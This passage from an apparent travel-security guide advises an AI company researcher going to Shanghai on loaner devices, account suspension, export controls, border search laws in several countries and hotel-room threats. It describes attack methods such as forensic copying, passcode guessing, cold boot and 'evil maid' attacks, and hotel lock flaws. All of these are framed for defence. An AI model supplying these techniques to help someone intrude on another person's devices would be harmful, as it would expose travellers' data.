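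Suspending a traveller's access protects her as well as the company. If an official tells her to log in to her employer's systems, she can truthfully say that she can't. But this works only if nobody at home can lift the suspension in response to a phone call. Help desks often restore access for locked-out travellers, and an attacker could call and pretend to be her. The help desk should refuse to restore her access until she is back and has passed the company's checks, however urgent the request seems.

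The company can't suspend the traveler's private accounts. Her personal email may contain a draft she once sent herself, and her photo backup may include whiteboard photos from her phone. She should keep these accounts off the loaner devices. She should also check that the temporary account isn't the recovery address for any of them, because someone who controlled it could use it to reset her passwords.

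### Recording its condition and testing it

Before handing over the laptop, the security team records its condition so they can check for tampering after the trip. In Fox News' *Trump's China summit*, Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, says the government gives travellers a device with a known "golden image" and compares the device's state before and after the trip.

Before the trip, the team calculates a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) of each system file on the laptop and stores the list where the laptop can't reach it. It also notes serial numbers and firmware versions and photographs the case and screws. After the trip, the team should calculate the hashes again and compare them with the stored list. It should start the laptop from a separate, trusted drive to do this, because malicious software could falsify a check that ran on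 the laptop's own system. Phones are harder to examine because manufacturers don't let owners read all of the storage, but the team can still record the system version, installed apps and management settings.

This method can reveal changes to system files, but someone who only copied the drive may have left no trace. It can also miss malicious software that ran only in memory and disappeared when the traveler shut the laptop down. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that nobody accessed the laptop, which is one reason to keep secrets off it.

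Two or three days before departure, the researcher should spend an hour working as she will in Shanghai, away from the office network and with her usual devices switched off. She opens her slides offline, plugs in a projector, sends an email and joins a video call. Once the administrator has suspended her access, she also tries to open her normal mail, the chat system, the code repository and the cluster. Each attempt should fail from both the loaner laptop and her usual one.

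The rehearsal reveals any access she forgot to set up, and it makes her less likely to improvise on the trip. A traveller whose mail doesn't work will soon look for a workaround, perhaps borrowing a computer or asking a colleague for a login. A test in California can't fully reproduce a Chinese network, where many foreign services are blocked, so she should also have a telephone number for help and be prepared to go without email for a day.

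### Four ways to travel

The loaner with limited email is one of four setups that the company could choose.

| Setup | What someone who copies the laptop gets | What a stolen login opens | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual laptop, hardened | Local code, notes and mail, and perhaps deleted files | Her normal systems, unless the company suspends her access | Ordinary countries |
| Loaner with limited email | Slides, the paper and a few days of mail | The temporary mailbox | Short trips to high-risk countries |
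| Loaner with a walled-off remote desktop | Very few files | Whatever that desktop can reach | Longer trips on which she has to work |
| No laptop | Nothing, though her phone is still exposed | The accounts on her phone | Visits of a day or two |

A traveler can harden their usual laptop by updating it, encrypting it and removing what they don't need. Berkeley Lab also advises logging out of password managers and clearing passwords from the browser. These steps suit a trip to a lower-risk country such as Portugal, but the lab evidently doesn't consider them enough for China, since it normally bars its own devices from countries on the Energy Department's risk list. A laptop that has been used daily for years is also hard to clean, because copies of old files remain in download folders, mail caches and backups.

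A remote desktop is a computer in the company's data centre that she operates through the loaner laptop. The laptop receives a picture of the screen and sends back her typing and mouse movements, so the files stay in the United States. The company blocks the desktop's connection to the cluster and the main code store, and disables copying and printing. An attacker who controls the laptop can still see whatever she sees and may be able to use the desktop through her session. A remote desktop could make sense for someone who has to spend a month abroad, but she hardly needs one for a four-day conference, and it would add a route into the company.

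Travelling without a laptop is the safest choice for anyone who can manage it. The US Air Force Office of Special Investigations puts it first in its advice: "If you can do without the device, don't take it." The researcher could send the organisers a PDF and present from their computer, as long as she never signs in to anything on it. But the loaner with limited email is the better choice for her, because she expects to revise the talk after the first day's sessions, and four days of typing on a phone might tempt her to borrow a machine.

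### Preparing the phone

A phone is harder to strip down than a laptop because people also use it to prove who they are. The researcher should leave her usual phone at home. The IT team sets up a loaner phone from factory settings with a new Apple or Google account, and doesn't restore a backup because that would copy her contacts and photographs onto it.

A traveller without her usual phone may have no way to confirm a login, as the Air Force office points out. The company can give her a new hardware security key used only for the temporary account. Private accounts are harder to arrange because her bank, for example, may insist on sending a code to her usual number. It is better to find this out before she flies to Shanghai. She can take a second payment card and put off her online banking until she gets home.

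She shouldn't move her usual SIM card into the loaner phone. Her login codes would then arrive on a device that somebody else might control, and many services let whoever receives such a code reset the password. A travel SIM with a new number, bought at home, avoids this, but the Chinese operator carrying the connection can still locate the phone and may be able to record ordinary calls and texts.

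If she links her existing messaging accounts to the loaner phone, old conversations may be copied onto it, and her group chats would show who is on her team. She should open a new account on the new number and set its messages to disappear after a day. She can use that account to keep in touch with her family and the colleague who handles her mail. People at the conference will probably want to use WeChat, China's main messaging and payment app. She can install it on the loaner, but she should write nothing there that she would mind an official reading.

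iOS and Android each have a hardened mode for people whom skilled attackers might target. Apple's Lockdown Mode blocks most types of message attachment, turns off some complex web features and refuses wired connections while the phone is locked. Android's Advanced Protection stops the owner from installing apps from unknown sources and restricts USB connections. These modes remove many of the features that spyware uses to get in, but they don't stop someone who has the phone and its passcode. The IT team should enrol an iPhone in the company's management system before anyone turns on Lockdown Mode, because the mode blocks enrolment.

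For government advice, Caltech refers its travellers to the US National Security Agency's *Mobile Device Best Practices When Traveling OCONUS*. OCONUS is military shorthand for "outside the continental United States".

### What the US delegation carried to Beijing

The US government took similar precautions when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fox News reported beforehand that many of the hundreds of officials and aides would leave their everyday phones behind. Officials on such trips often use "clean" phones and temporary laptops and accounts, with limited access to cloud storage. Some messages go through controlled channels, and aides deliver others in person. Travellers bring approved chargers and battery packs, because a rigged USB port could copy data or install malicious software. The precautions were also due to cover business leaders in the delegation, which was expected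 to include executives from Apple, Qualcomm and BlackRock.

This account comes from current and former officials, so it describes common practice and may not match the exact rules for that trip. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy told Fox News that China protects personal privacy by law. An AFP reporter who travelled with the president did see some of the precautions first-hand (The News, *Showdowns and spycraft on Trump-Xi summit sidelines*, 2026). Officials and journalists had been advised to use phones and laptops they could wipe or throw away at home. Before boarding Air Force One, they had to hand over the badges and pins their Chinese hosts had given them, which went into a bin at the foot of the stairs with the delegation's burner phones.

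The precautions were better documented on Trump's next trip to China, in November. After takeoff from Shenzhen, a crew member collected the spare phones that White House staff had used, to be erased or destroyed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Air Force One journalists required to surrender phones over espionage fears*. Reporters had to keep any phone they had used in China in a Faraday bag, which blocks wireless signals, until they landed in the United States. Many had left their usual phones, laptops and smartwatches in such bags on the plane throughout the visit and could use them again on the flight home. Reporters who had taken their everyday phones into China had no phone to use on the flight. It was unclear who had ordered the measure or what had prompted it, according to *Reporters' Phones Confiscated Aboard Air Force One After Trump Leaves China* (Katz, 2026).

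None of these reports identifies a phone that was tampered with. They show how seriously the US government takes the risk, but a president's staff are far more attractive targets than a conference speaker. The delegation also had resources that the researcher won't have. US officials often set up temporary secure rooms in hotels for sensitive conversations, whereas she should plan to avoid such conversations until she gets home.

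### Export controls on what she carries and opens

US law can treat a laptop carried abroad as an export. Caltech warns its staff that taking controlled technical data out of the country without a licence or an exemption breaks the rules, even if the traveller shows it to nobody. Travellers therefore need to know before they pack whether any of the data on their devices is controlled, even if it is encrypted.

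Opening a document abroad can raise the same problem. If the researcher reads controlled data in Shanghai through a remote desktop, the file stays on a server in the United States but the information has reached China. A remote desktop reduces the risk of theft but doesn't settle whether the access is legal. Conversation can raise the problem too, because giving technical help to a foreign person may require government approval. Her employer's export lawyer should review her slides and the questions she is likely to get after her talk.

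The Commerce Department's rules generally don't cover information that is already public, such as her paper, but they can cover unpublished results added to the same slides. Caltech points out that under the State Department's regulations, the "fundamental research exclusion", which frees much open university research from control, ends at the US border. Those regulations deal mainly with military technology, so they probably matter less to her than to a colleague who works on defence projects.

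Staff may need paperwork for their equipment. Caltech's travellers typically carry an invoice describing the equipment and its value, and may also have to file an electronic export declaration for any item worth more than $2,500. A top-end research laptop might exceed that threshold, but a modest loaner would not.

Two US measures from 2026 concern access to AI systems and may affect whether employees can log in abroad. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. DW quotes the company's statement that it applied "whether inside or outside the United States". The restriction therefore depended on nationality, not location. As reported, the order would not have stopped a US citizen from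 logging in from Shanghai, but it would have barred a Canadian colleague in San Francisco from using the models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, so they no longer affect travel, but they show how quickly the rules can change during a trip. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

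The second measure took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026), which issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. An employee of a US developer who logs in to her company's own cluster from a hotel in Shanghai doesn't fit that description.

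Neither measure appears to bar the researcher from logging in during her trip, but the older rules on technical data still apply. A non-public order might also apply, as HSF Kramer notes that the bureau increasingly sends letters imposing licence requirements on individual companies. The company's export lawyer should check for such a letter shortly before she leaves. Most of this won't affect her in practice, because her temporary account can't reach the models or the cluster.

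### How good preparation fails

One exception made for convenience can defeat most of these precautions. A password manager, for example, stores all of a person's passwords behind a single login and copies them to each device where she signs in. If the researcher signs in to it on the loaner to look up her airline password, she also brings the passwords for her private email and any that her team shares. She should have a new, separate store with only the few passwords she needs for the trip.

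A traveler who brings her personal phone along with the loaner loses much of the loaner's protection. The loaner has none of her photos or music, so she might pack her own phone for the flight, intending to leave it switched off. But an official at the border can ask for both phones, and she might later turn hers on for a minute because she can't find a restaurant with the loaner. A smartwatch is easier to forget, but it may also show her messages and calendar.

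Problems with slides tend to arise after they have been reviewed. Suppose a reviewer approves a researcher's slides on Monday, a new experiment finishes on Wednesday, and she adds the chart on the plane because it makes the talk better. The audience then sees an unpublished result that nobody has checked for secrets or compliance with export rules. After approval, she can still correct a typo or reorder the slides, but anything new has to wait for the next paper.

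Colleagues can accidentally undo the preparation. Someone who needs a quick answer may send an internal document to the traveler's temporary address, or add that address to a meeting whose title reveals a project's name. Before the trip, the traveler's manager should tell the team not to send the traveler any work. If an important decision can't wait until the traveler returns, somebody else should have the authority to make it.

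Finally, if the loaner is slow or has a broken keyboard, the next traveller will hear about it and quietly take her usual laptop. The IT team should ask each returning traveller what didn't work and fix it before lending the device again.

### The packing list for Shanghai

The researcher takes:

- the loaner laptop, fully shut down, with the published paper, the approved slides in PDF and her travel documents
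- the loaner phone in its hardened mode, with a travel SIM and a new number
- one new hardware security key, which works only with the temporary account
- the company's own chargers, cables and battery pack, and an adapter for the projector
- a blank paper notebook
- a printed sheet with her flights, the hotel's address in Chinese, and telephone numbers for the company's security team and the nearest consulate of her country
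- her passport, any visa she needs, the invoice for the equipment and two payment cards

She leaves at home:

- her usual laptop, phone, tablet and smartwatch
- her usual hardware security key and her company badge
- all USB sticks and external drives
- old notebooks, printed drafts and business cards with her direct number

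## Crossing the border with a phone and laptop

The researcher reaches passport control in Shanghai with a loaner laptop and phone, both switched off. If an officer asks for them, what she loses depends mostly on how long the officer keeps them and whether she unlocks them.

### What an officer can do with a device

An officer can quickly search an unlocked phone by hand. In May 2024 an officer at Washington's Dulles airport opened a traveller's photo app, switched to the hidden album and found child abuse images within about two minutes, according to the appeals court ruling in *United States v. Belmonte Cardozo*. An officer interested in AI could type a project's name into the search box just as fast. A search by hand can also leave a permanent record. At New York's JFK airport in 2019, an officer scrolled through a traveller's phone and photographed what was on it, according to the Second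 Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Alisigwe* (2026).

In a few minutes, someone holding an unlocked phone can also install an app or link the owner's messaging account to a second device. Many messaging apps require only one scan of a QR code to link the second device, which then receives every new message.

Forensic copying takes longer. An officer connects the device to a tool that copies its storage and sorts the contents. At 100 megabytes a second, copying a 256-gigabyte laptop drive takes about 43 minutes, but the analysis can take much longer. The *Belmonte Cardozo* ruling describes an earlier case in which agents spent a month on one iPhone and produced an 896-page report listing the owner's contacts, emails, chats, photos, browsing history, calls and the precise coordinates of his past locations. Forensic tools can sometimes recover deleted files too, so deleting chat logs just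 before travelling is less safe than never having them on the phone.

Someone who keeps a device for several days can also open the case, alter the firmware or add a component that records what the owner types.

Like an encrypted laptop, a phone is much harder to copy when it is off than when its screen is only locked. If an iPhone is off, a forensic tool has to guess the passcode on the phone itself, and Apple designed it so that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds. If the tool got around the limit on wrong guesses, it could try all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. A random passcode of six lowercase letters and digits would take up to five and a half years to guess.

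The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US group that trains journalists in digital security, advises travellers to switch off their devices before a border check and use a long, unique passcode. It also tells them to install updates, because the makers of forensic tools spend months looking for flaws to exploit. The Chinese edition of *US border device search figures and the unlock decision before travel* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, relays this advice.

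| Time with the device | Switched off and encrypted | Locked, but unlocked earlier that day | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Serial numbers and the SIM card | Also any messages that appear on the lock screen | Reading, searching, photographing, installing an app |
| Hours | A scrambled copy of the laptop's drive, and guesses at the passcode | Perhaps most of the contents, if the tool works on that model | A full copy, perhaps with deleted files |
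| Days | More guesses, and changes to hardware or firmware | The same, with more time to find a working tool | All of the above |

Even if encryption stops an attacker from reading a laptop's drive, the attacker may still be able to tamper with the laptop so that it captures the passphrase the next time the researcher types it.

### The law in China

On 26 April 2024, China's Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage and counter-espionage, announced separate rules for its officers in administrative and criminal cases. Both sets took effect on 1 July 2024, according to the state newspaper Global Times. Radio Free Asia's *New rules let China's state security police check people's devices* lists what officers may gather in an investigation, including texts, emails, group chats, documents, images, apps and log records. One officer can make inquiries after showing a police ID card, and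 two officers can collect evidence after showing theirs.

Chinascope's *Warrantless Phone Searches Allowed Under New Chinese National Security Regulations* reports that officers need approval for these searches from a superior at municipal level or above. That approval comes from within the same organisation, however, and a traveller at an airport cannot check it.

China's Customs Law separately lets customs officers inspect articles that people bring in or take out, and consult and copy related records. A customs list from 1993 bars storage media whose contents the authorities consider harmful to the country's politics, economy, culture or morals. That is broad enough to cover a saved newspaper article, so the researcher shouldn't save reading for the flight on the laptop.

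Encryption on an ordinary laptop should not cause trouble by itself. China's Cryptography Law, in force since 1 January 2020, requires import licences for some commercial encryption products but exempts those for the mass consumer market. Built-in disk encryption on a standard laptop appears to be exempt. A specialised encrypted drive or a company's own security hardware might not be, so the employer's lawyers should check before anyone travels with one.

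Nobody has published a count of device searches at Chinese borders. Chinascope reported in 2024 that customs officers in Shenzhen and Shanghai had begun randomly checking arriving travellers' phones and laptops. Asia Business Daily's *Regulation on Random Security Checks Scheduled for Implementation in July* mentions similar checks, but only as claims, and it gets both the ministry and the date of the announcement wrong. These reports make it plausible that some visitors have had their phones checked, but they don't show how common the checks were or whether they continued.

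### Password orders in Hong Kong and Britain

Hong Kong has its own legal system, and its rules on passwords are more explicit. Police could already search a device they reasonably suspected of holding evidence of a national security offence, if they had a magistrate's warrant or getting one wasn't reasonably practicable. Amendments that took effect on 23 March 2026 also let them order people to provide passwords or other help opening the device, according to a government paper for lawmakers, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026).

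The order can go to a suspect or to anyone who police reasonably believe owns, possesses or controls the device, has used it, has permission to use it, or knows the password. A colleague who set up the laptop could therefore receive one. Refusing without a reasonable excuse carries up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000 (about US$13,000). Knowingly giving false information that matters to the search carries up to three years and HK$500,000.

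A person cannot refuse to hand over a password on the ground that it would lead to incriminating evidence. Prosecutors generally cannot use the act of handing it over against that person, but they can use whatever police find on the device.

The Hong Kong power also covers material "accessible by means of the equipment", which would include a company's cloud storage if the laptop can open it. The company should therefore suspend a traveller's normal accounts for a trip to Hong Kong, as it would for Shanghai. These rules apply to investigations and do not authorise routine checks of arriving passengers, so they are unlikely to affect someone changing planes in Hong Kong. Travellers should still know about the rules because the penalties are severe.

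The Hong Kong government defends the change by citing similar laws in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore. The British law, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, lets the authorities demand the key to encrypted material.

Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000 lets officers at British ports and airports question travellers and examine their devices to find out whether they appear to be involved in terrorism. Schedule 3 of the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 creates a similar power for hostile activity on behalf of a foreign state. Officers need no prior suspicion to use either power, and wilful refusal to cooperate is an offence. The 2019 power is more relevant to AI staff because it is aimed at espionage.

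### What US officers may do

The researcher also crosses the US border in both directions, and her Chinese counterparts cross it when they visit. In April 2026 the Chinese authorities urged travellers to avoid Seattle's airport after US officials turned away 20 scholars, according to *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, a guide for Chinese companies by the law firm Steptoe. The firm recommends much the same precautions that a US developer would take for Shanghai, such as clean travel devices, as little data as possible and a written procedure for staff.

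U.S. Customs and Border Protection's directive *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, divides searches into basic and advanced. In an advanced search, an officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the device's contents. This requires a senior supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation of the laws the agency enforces or a national security concern. Any other search is basic and requires no suspicion. A search is still basic if the officer uses equipment only to get past a password, so travellers may have less protection than they would expect from the two labels.

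Officers may not deliberately use the device to open data stored only remotely. They ask the traveller to disconnect it from all networks or do so themselves. They may request a passcode, but they may not upload it to the agency's systems and must destroy their record of it when they no longer need it for the search. They must treat business information as confidential, but they may still inspect it.

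The agency can also hold a device after its owner leaves the airport, normally for no more than five days, though managers can extend the hold. The officer must give the owner a receipt, Form 6051D. After the search, the agency may keep copies of the data for up to 21 days while it decides whether it has grounds to retain any of it. It can keep the copies longer if, for example, it has probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a relevant crime.

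These limits don't bind Homeland Security Investigations, a separate investigative agency that follows its own policy when officers pass it a device or a copy. Reason's *Border agents seized and copied an immigration policy critic's phone* (2026) describes how officers took immigration lawyer Andrew Lattarulo's phone at Boston's airport in September 2025. They returned it after eight days but kept a complete copy of its data. On 13 November 2026, a judge temporarily barred the government from searching that copy, finding that Lattarulo would probably succeed in showing retaliation for his public criticism. The dispute over the data may last for years.

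US Customs and Border Protection applies the same directive to people leaving the country, and the directive lists export-controlled information and the theft of proprietary information among the things a search may uncover. An AI researcher flying to Shanghai with unpublished training code could therefore run into trouble before she boards. An officer would have little to object to if she carried only her published paper and the approved slides.

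### How often US officers search, and whom

Steptoe takes its annual counts from the agency's published figures. Officers searched 41,767 devices in fiscal year 2023, 47,047 in 2024 and 55,318 in 2025. The agency processed more than 419 million travellers in 2025, so it searched the devices of about one in 7,600. Advanced searches made up 7.9 percent of that year's searches, or roughly 4,400.

Device searches at the US border have continued to rise. *US border device search figures and the unlock decision before travel* cites data that the Canadian broadcaster CBC News obtained for October 2025 to June 2026. Officers carried out 47,517 basic and 4,564 advanced searches in those nine months, 32 percent more than in the same period a year earlier. They had already done more advanced searches than in the whole previous fiscal year.

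About three-quarters of the 2025 searches involved people who were not US citizens, and refusing to unlock a device has more serious consequences for them. The directive requires all travellers to present their devices in a condition that allows inspection. A citizen who declines to unlock a phone may lose it for days or weeks and face a long wait, but officers won't refuse a citizen entry for that reason alone. They can turn away a visa holder who declines. A permanent resident may face questions about their status, according to advice summarised in the Chinese edition of the anoni.net article.

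A US developer with many foreign staff should therefore not require everyone to refuse to unlock their devices. That rule might suit a US citizen in San Francisco, but a Canadian colleague who followed it could lose the trip, and perhaps later trips too. It makes more sense to send both with devices they can safely unlock.

### The courts' disagreement over warrants

US courts have disagreed about phone searches at the border since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Riley v. California*. The Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, because a phone contains so much of its owner's private life. It left open whether other exceptions to the warrant rule, such as the one for borders, could still apply to phones.

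The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided on 17 September 2026 that officers need neither a warrant nor any suspicion to search a phone at the border. It reasoned that *Riley* concerned a different exception to the warrant requirement, which lets police search people they arrest to find weapons and preserve evidence. Police don't need to search a phone's data for either purpose. Border searches rest on the state's right to control who and what enters the country, and the court thought this right extended to phones. The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, had approved manual searches without suspicion on 6 July, as National Law Review's *Your Phone Can Be Searched at the Border Without a Warrant* (2026) reports.

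The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, took a middle position in *Belmonte Cardozo* a week later. It allows manual searches without suspicion but requires some suspicion for a forensic search. The judges reasoned that an officer scrolling by hand eventually runs out of time and patience, whereas a forensic search copies everything, including files the owner has deleted. They also argued that a forensic copy outlasts an officer's memory, but this is their weakest argument because the officer at JFK photographed the screen.

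Amy Peikoff of the Pacific Legal Foundation, quoted in Reason, counts seven appeals courts that never require a warrant to search a device at the border and two, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits, that require one in at least some cases. Peikoff has an interest in presenting the courts as divided, because she is one of the lawyers behind the *Anibowei v. Blanche Petition for Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to decide the question. But the courts do disagree about forensic searches. According to the Chinese edition, the law firm Holland & Knight finds that the Fourth and Ninth Circuits require reasonable suspicion for these searches and the Eleventh does not.

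The petition argues that *Riley*'s reasoning applies equally at the border, and that the case for searching data there is weak. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that data on a phone still enters the country with the phone, even if the owner could have sent it over the internet. The government waived its right to respond to the petition on 14 September. As of 25 September, the U.S. Supreme Court docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case.

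The outcome would matter a great deal to someone who travels with a full laptop, but less to the researcher. If she lands in San Francisco, the Ninth Circuit's stricter rule on forensic searches applies, but an officer could still scroll through her phone.

### At the counter in Shanghai

The employer should decide before the trip what the traveler will do if a border officer asks her to unlock her devices, because she will judge poorly when she has just come off a long flight and the officer is holding her passport. She might refuse out of loyalty to the employer, even though the laptop contains nothing worth protecting, or agree to everything, including a request to phone a colleague for a login. The employer should tell her in writing that she may unlock the loaned phone and laptop when an officer requires it, and that she won't be in trouble for doing so.

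Before landing, she deletes the mail stored on the loaners, signs out of the temporary mailbox and switches both devices off. She has turned off face and fingerprint unlocking, so nobody can open the phone by holding it up to her face. Its passcode is one that she uses nowhere else. If an officer asks for a device, she follows this procedure:

1. **Find out who is asking.** She politely asks which agency the officer belongs to, whether this is a request or an order, and whether an interpreter is available. She doesn't argue about the law.
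2. **Give a short, true explanation.** "This is a company loaner for the conference, and it has my paper and slides on it" is enough. If the officer asks why it is so empty, she says that her employer issues such laptops for trips.
3. **Unlock it if the officer insists.** She turns on airplane mode and types the passcode herself, which makes it less likely that someone will write it down.
4. **Decline to log in to anything else.** She can truthfully say that her employer has suspended her work accounts. Her private accounts require the security key she left at home.
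5. **Ask for a receipt if the officer takes the device away.** She also asks where it is going and when she can collect it. She doesn't sign a document that she can't read.

She should not claim to have forgotten the passcode or hide files in a secret part of the drive. Steptoe warns that US officers may treat this as a false statement or as obstruction, both of which can be serious federal crimes. An official in Shanghai is unlikely to be more lenient. She won't need to hide anything if she carries a loaner with only conference material on it.

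Refusing to unlock her devices would gain her very little, since it would protect only a published paper. No public record shows what usually happens to visitors who refuse in China, but an officer could plausibly keep the devices, send her home or question her for longer. Questioning is a greater danger than unlocking the devices because she knows the recipe and could be asked for hours about her other work. The choice would be much harder for someone carrying their usual laptop, which is a good reason not to bring it.

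As soon as she is out of the inspection area, she writes down in her paper notebook:

- the time, the place, the agency and any names or badge numbers
- which devices the officers handled, and for how long she couldn't see them
- whether anyone connected a cable, inserted a drive or installed something
- which passcodes she entered or said aloud
- what the officers asked about, as close to word for word as she can manage

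The officer's questions may be the most useful part of the traveler's notes. If an officer asks about a colleague by name, the company learns that the officer knows of that colleague, whereas a question about the weather in California is probably small talk. The traveler should write only facts, since somebody may read the notebook when she leaves the country.

Then she calls the company's security team from a phone that the officers haven't handled, such as the one at the hotel desk. A local operator may be able to listen, so she says only that officers inspected her devices and reads out the times. The team closes the temporary account immediately. If officers are holding her or won't return her passport, she asks to contact her consulate. The printed sheet has both numbers in case officers have taken her phone.

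### When a device has left her sight

If an officer takes the laptop into another room for ten minutes, the researcher should treat it as compromised, even if it looks unchanged when it comes back. She can't tell whether the officer copied the drive, altered it or did neither. The security team's checks after the trip will come too late, because she needs to know that afternoon whether she can use the laptop.

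The same applies to the phone, though doing without it is more of a nuisance. She switches both devices off, keeps them in her bag and doesn't enter any more passwords on them. She could buy a cheap local phone for maps and calls, but she shouldn't sign in to any existing account on it. The organisers should already have her slides as a PDF, so she can still give the talk from their computer.

A search that she watches from start to finish is less serious. If an officer scrolls through the phone in front of her and connects nothing to it, the company should assume the officer read everything on it, but she can probably keep using it for taxis and the conference programme. If she looked away or isn't sure, she follows the stricter rule. Replacing a modest loaner costs perhaps a thousand dollars, so borderline cases are hardly worth arguing about.

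### The odds of a search and what it would yield

The US rate of one in 7,600 is an average over everyone who crosses the border, including families on holiday and commuters from Mexico. Officers often choose in advance whom to search. An officer was waiting for Belmonte Cardozo when he landed at Dulles, and officers met Lattarulo as he left the plane. Officers stopped the traveller in the Second Circuit case twice in two years. For a person who interests the authorities, the chance of a search may be thousands of times the average.

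The researcher could be such a person in Shanghai. If she needs a visa, her application names her employer, and the conference programme lists her subject and the day of her talk. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether officials act on this information, so any figure for her trip would be a guess.

A loaner laptop can be worth preparing even if border searches are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing one takes $500 of staff time and that losing the contents of the traveler's usual laptop to a rival would cost the company $10 million. The loaner is then worthwhile if more than one trip in 20,000 would otherwise end in such a loss. Even the average US search rate is well above that, though not every search would lead to a loss. If the loss were $1 million instead, the threshold would be one trip in 2,000.

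An officer who copied everything on the loaner would learn little beyond the names of the few people she has called from the new number, though those names have some value to someone planning an approach. The officer would probably learn more by asking about her daily activities.

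## Protecting devices in hotels, at the venue and on local networks

When the researcher leaves her laptop in her Shanghai hotel room and goes down to breakfast, someone can examine it without having to ask her for it. RAND's 2024 report on model weights warns that capable attackers, including states, will be able to reach devices left in hotel rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this method especially relevant to insights, because researchers often travel to conferences with laptops that hold code and research documents.

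For the 2024 report, experts estimated how likely a single operation is to succeed with each method of attack, and RAND condensed their answers into scores from 1 to 5. Three of the methods suit a hotel or a conference hall:

| Method of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching devices away from the office | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting USB sticks and other rigged devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
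| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A score of 1 means an attack has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points. A crime syndicate (OC3) that targets a device outside the office therefore has a 40 to 60 percent chance. The chance is 60 to 80 percent for a leading state-sponsored group (OC4) and more than 80 percent for a state's top-priority operation (OC5).

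These scores are rough, and the experts disagreed more about physical attacks than about hacking. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic security, and they counted an attack as successful only if it brought the thief closer to the model weights. An attack on the researcher's loaner would therefore probably count as a failure even if the intruder copied the whole drive, because nothing on it leads to the weights. The scores are a better guide to the risk for a colleague who brings her usual laptop.

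### What an intruder gains from an unattended laptop

How much an intruder can take from a laptop in an empty room depends largely on whether its owner switched it off. A running laptop is the most exposed, even when locked. The lock screen will stop a casual snoop, but the ports and wireless connections may still be active, and a skilled intruder can try to take the encryption key from memory. In a cold boot attack, for example, the intruder chills the memory chips so that they hold their contents for longer, then restarts the laptop with software that copies those contents. Some newer laptops make this harder by encrypting their memory or using memory chips that are difficult to remove.

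A sleeping laptop is only slightly safer, because the same attack usually works on it. Many people close the lid and think they have shut the laptop down.

Even switching the laptop off may not be enough. Many Windows laptops fetch the drive's encryption key from a built-in security chip at start-up, before anyone types a password, so an intruder can load the key into memory by turning the laptop on. The IT team should therefore set the loaner to require a PIN or passphrase before it unlocks the drive.

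The intruder then needs the passphrase, and the easiest way to get it is from the owner. RAND describes attackers who hide a camera in the hotel room, record the owner typing the passphrase and use it to unlock a copy of the drive. An intruder could also replace the start-up software with a version that records the passphrase, or add a component that records every keystroke. Security specialists call this an "evil maid" attack. It works only if the owner types the passphrase afterwards, so she can defeat it by not using a laptop she has left unattended.

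| Defence | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption, with the laptop off and a start-up passphrase | Reading the drive, or a copy of it | A camera or added component that captures the passphrase |
| Verified start-up, in which the laptop checks that its start-up software carries a trusted signature | A fake start-up program | Added hardware, cameras and flaws in the signed software |
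| Tamper seals over the screws | Nothing, though a broken seal reveals that someone opened the case | Attacks through the ports, and an intruder who can copy the seal |
| Room safe | Opportunistic thieves | Hotel staff, who can open it when a guest forgets the code, and anyone they help |

Encryption and verified start-up take almost no effort, so every loaner should have both. Tamper-evident seals take more. Glitter nail polish makes a good seal because the pattern of flakes is very hard to reproduce, but someone has to photograph it before the trip, and the traveller has to compare it with the photograph each time she returns to her room. Seals are worth the effort only if she will stop using the laptop when the pattern looks wrong. An intact seal doesn't rule out tampering, since an intruder may have used only the USB port. The hotel safe is fine for spare cash but shouldn't be relied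 on to protect devices.

### Hotel locks have a poor record

In 2003 a laptop disappeared from a hotel room in Berlin during a security conference, and the door showed no sign of a break-in. The theft led two of the owner's colleagues, researchers at the Finnish security company F-Secure, to spend years studying hotel locks. In 2018 they showed that they could use a flaw in Assa Abloy's Vision lock system to turn an ordinary keycard into a master key for a whole hotel. Assa Abloy had already issued a software fix. Nobody has established whether the Berlin thief used a similar method.

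Ordinary thieves can also exploit such flaws. In July 2012 a security researcher, Cody Brocious, showed how to open Onity locks with less than $50 of equipment, small enough to hide in a marker pen. That September someone stole a guest's laptop from a locked room at a Hyatt in Houston, one of several thefts covered in The Verge's *Vulnerable keycard locks linked to Texas hotel room burglaries* (2012). A full repair required new hardware in every lock, and Onity refused for months to pay for the circuit boards. In 2024 RAND thought many of these locks might still be vulnerable.

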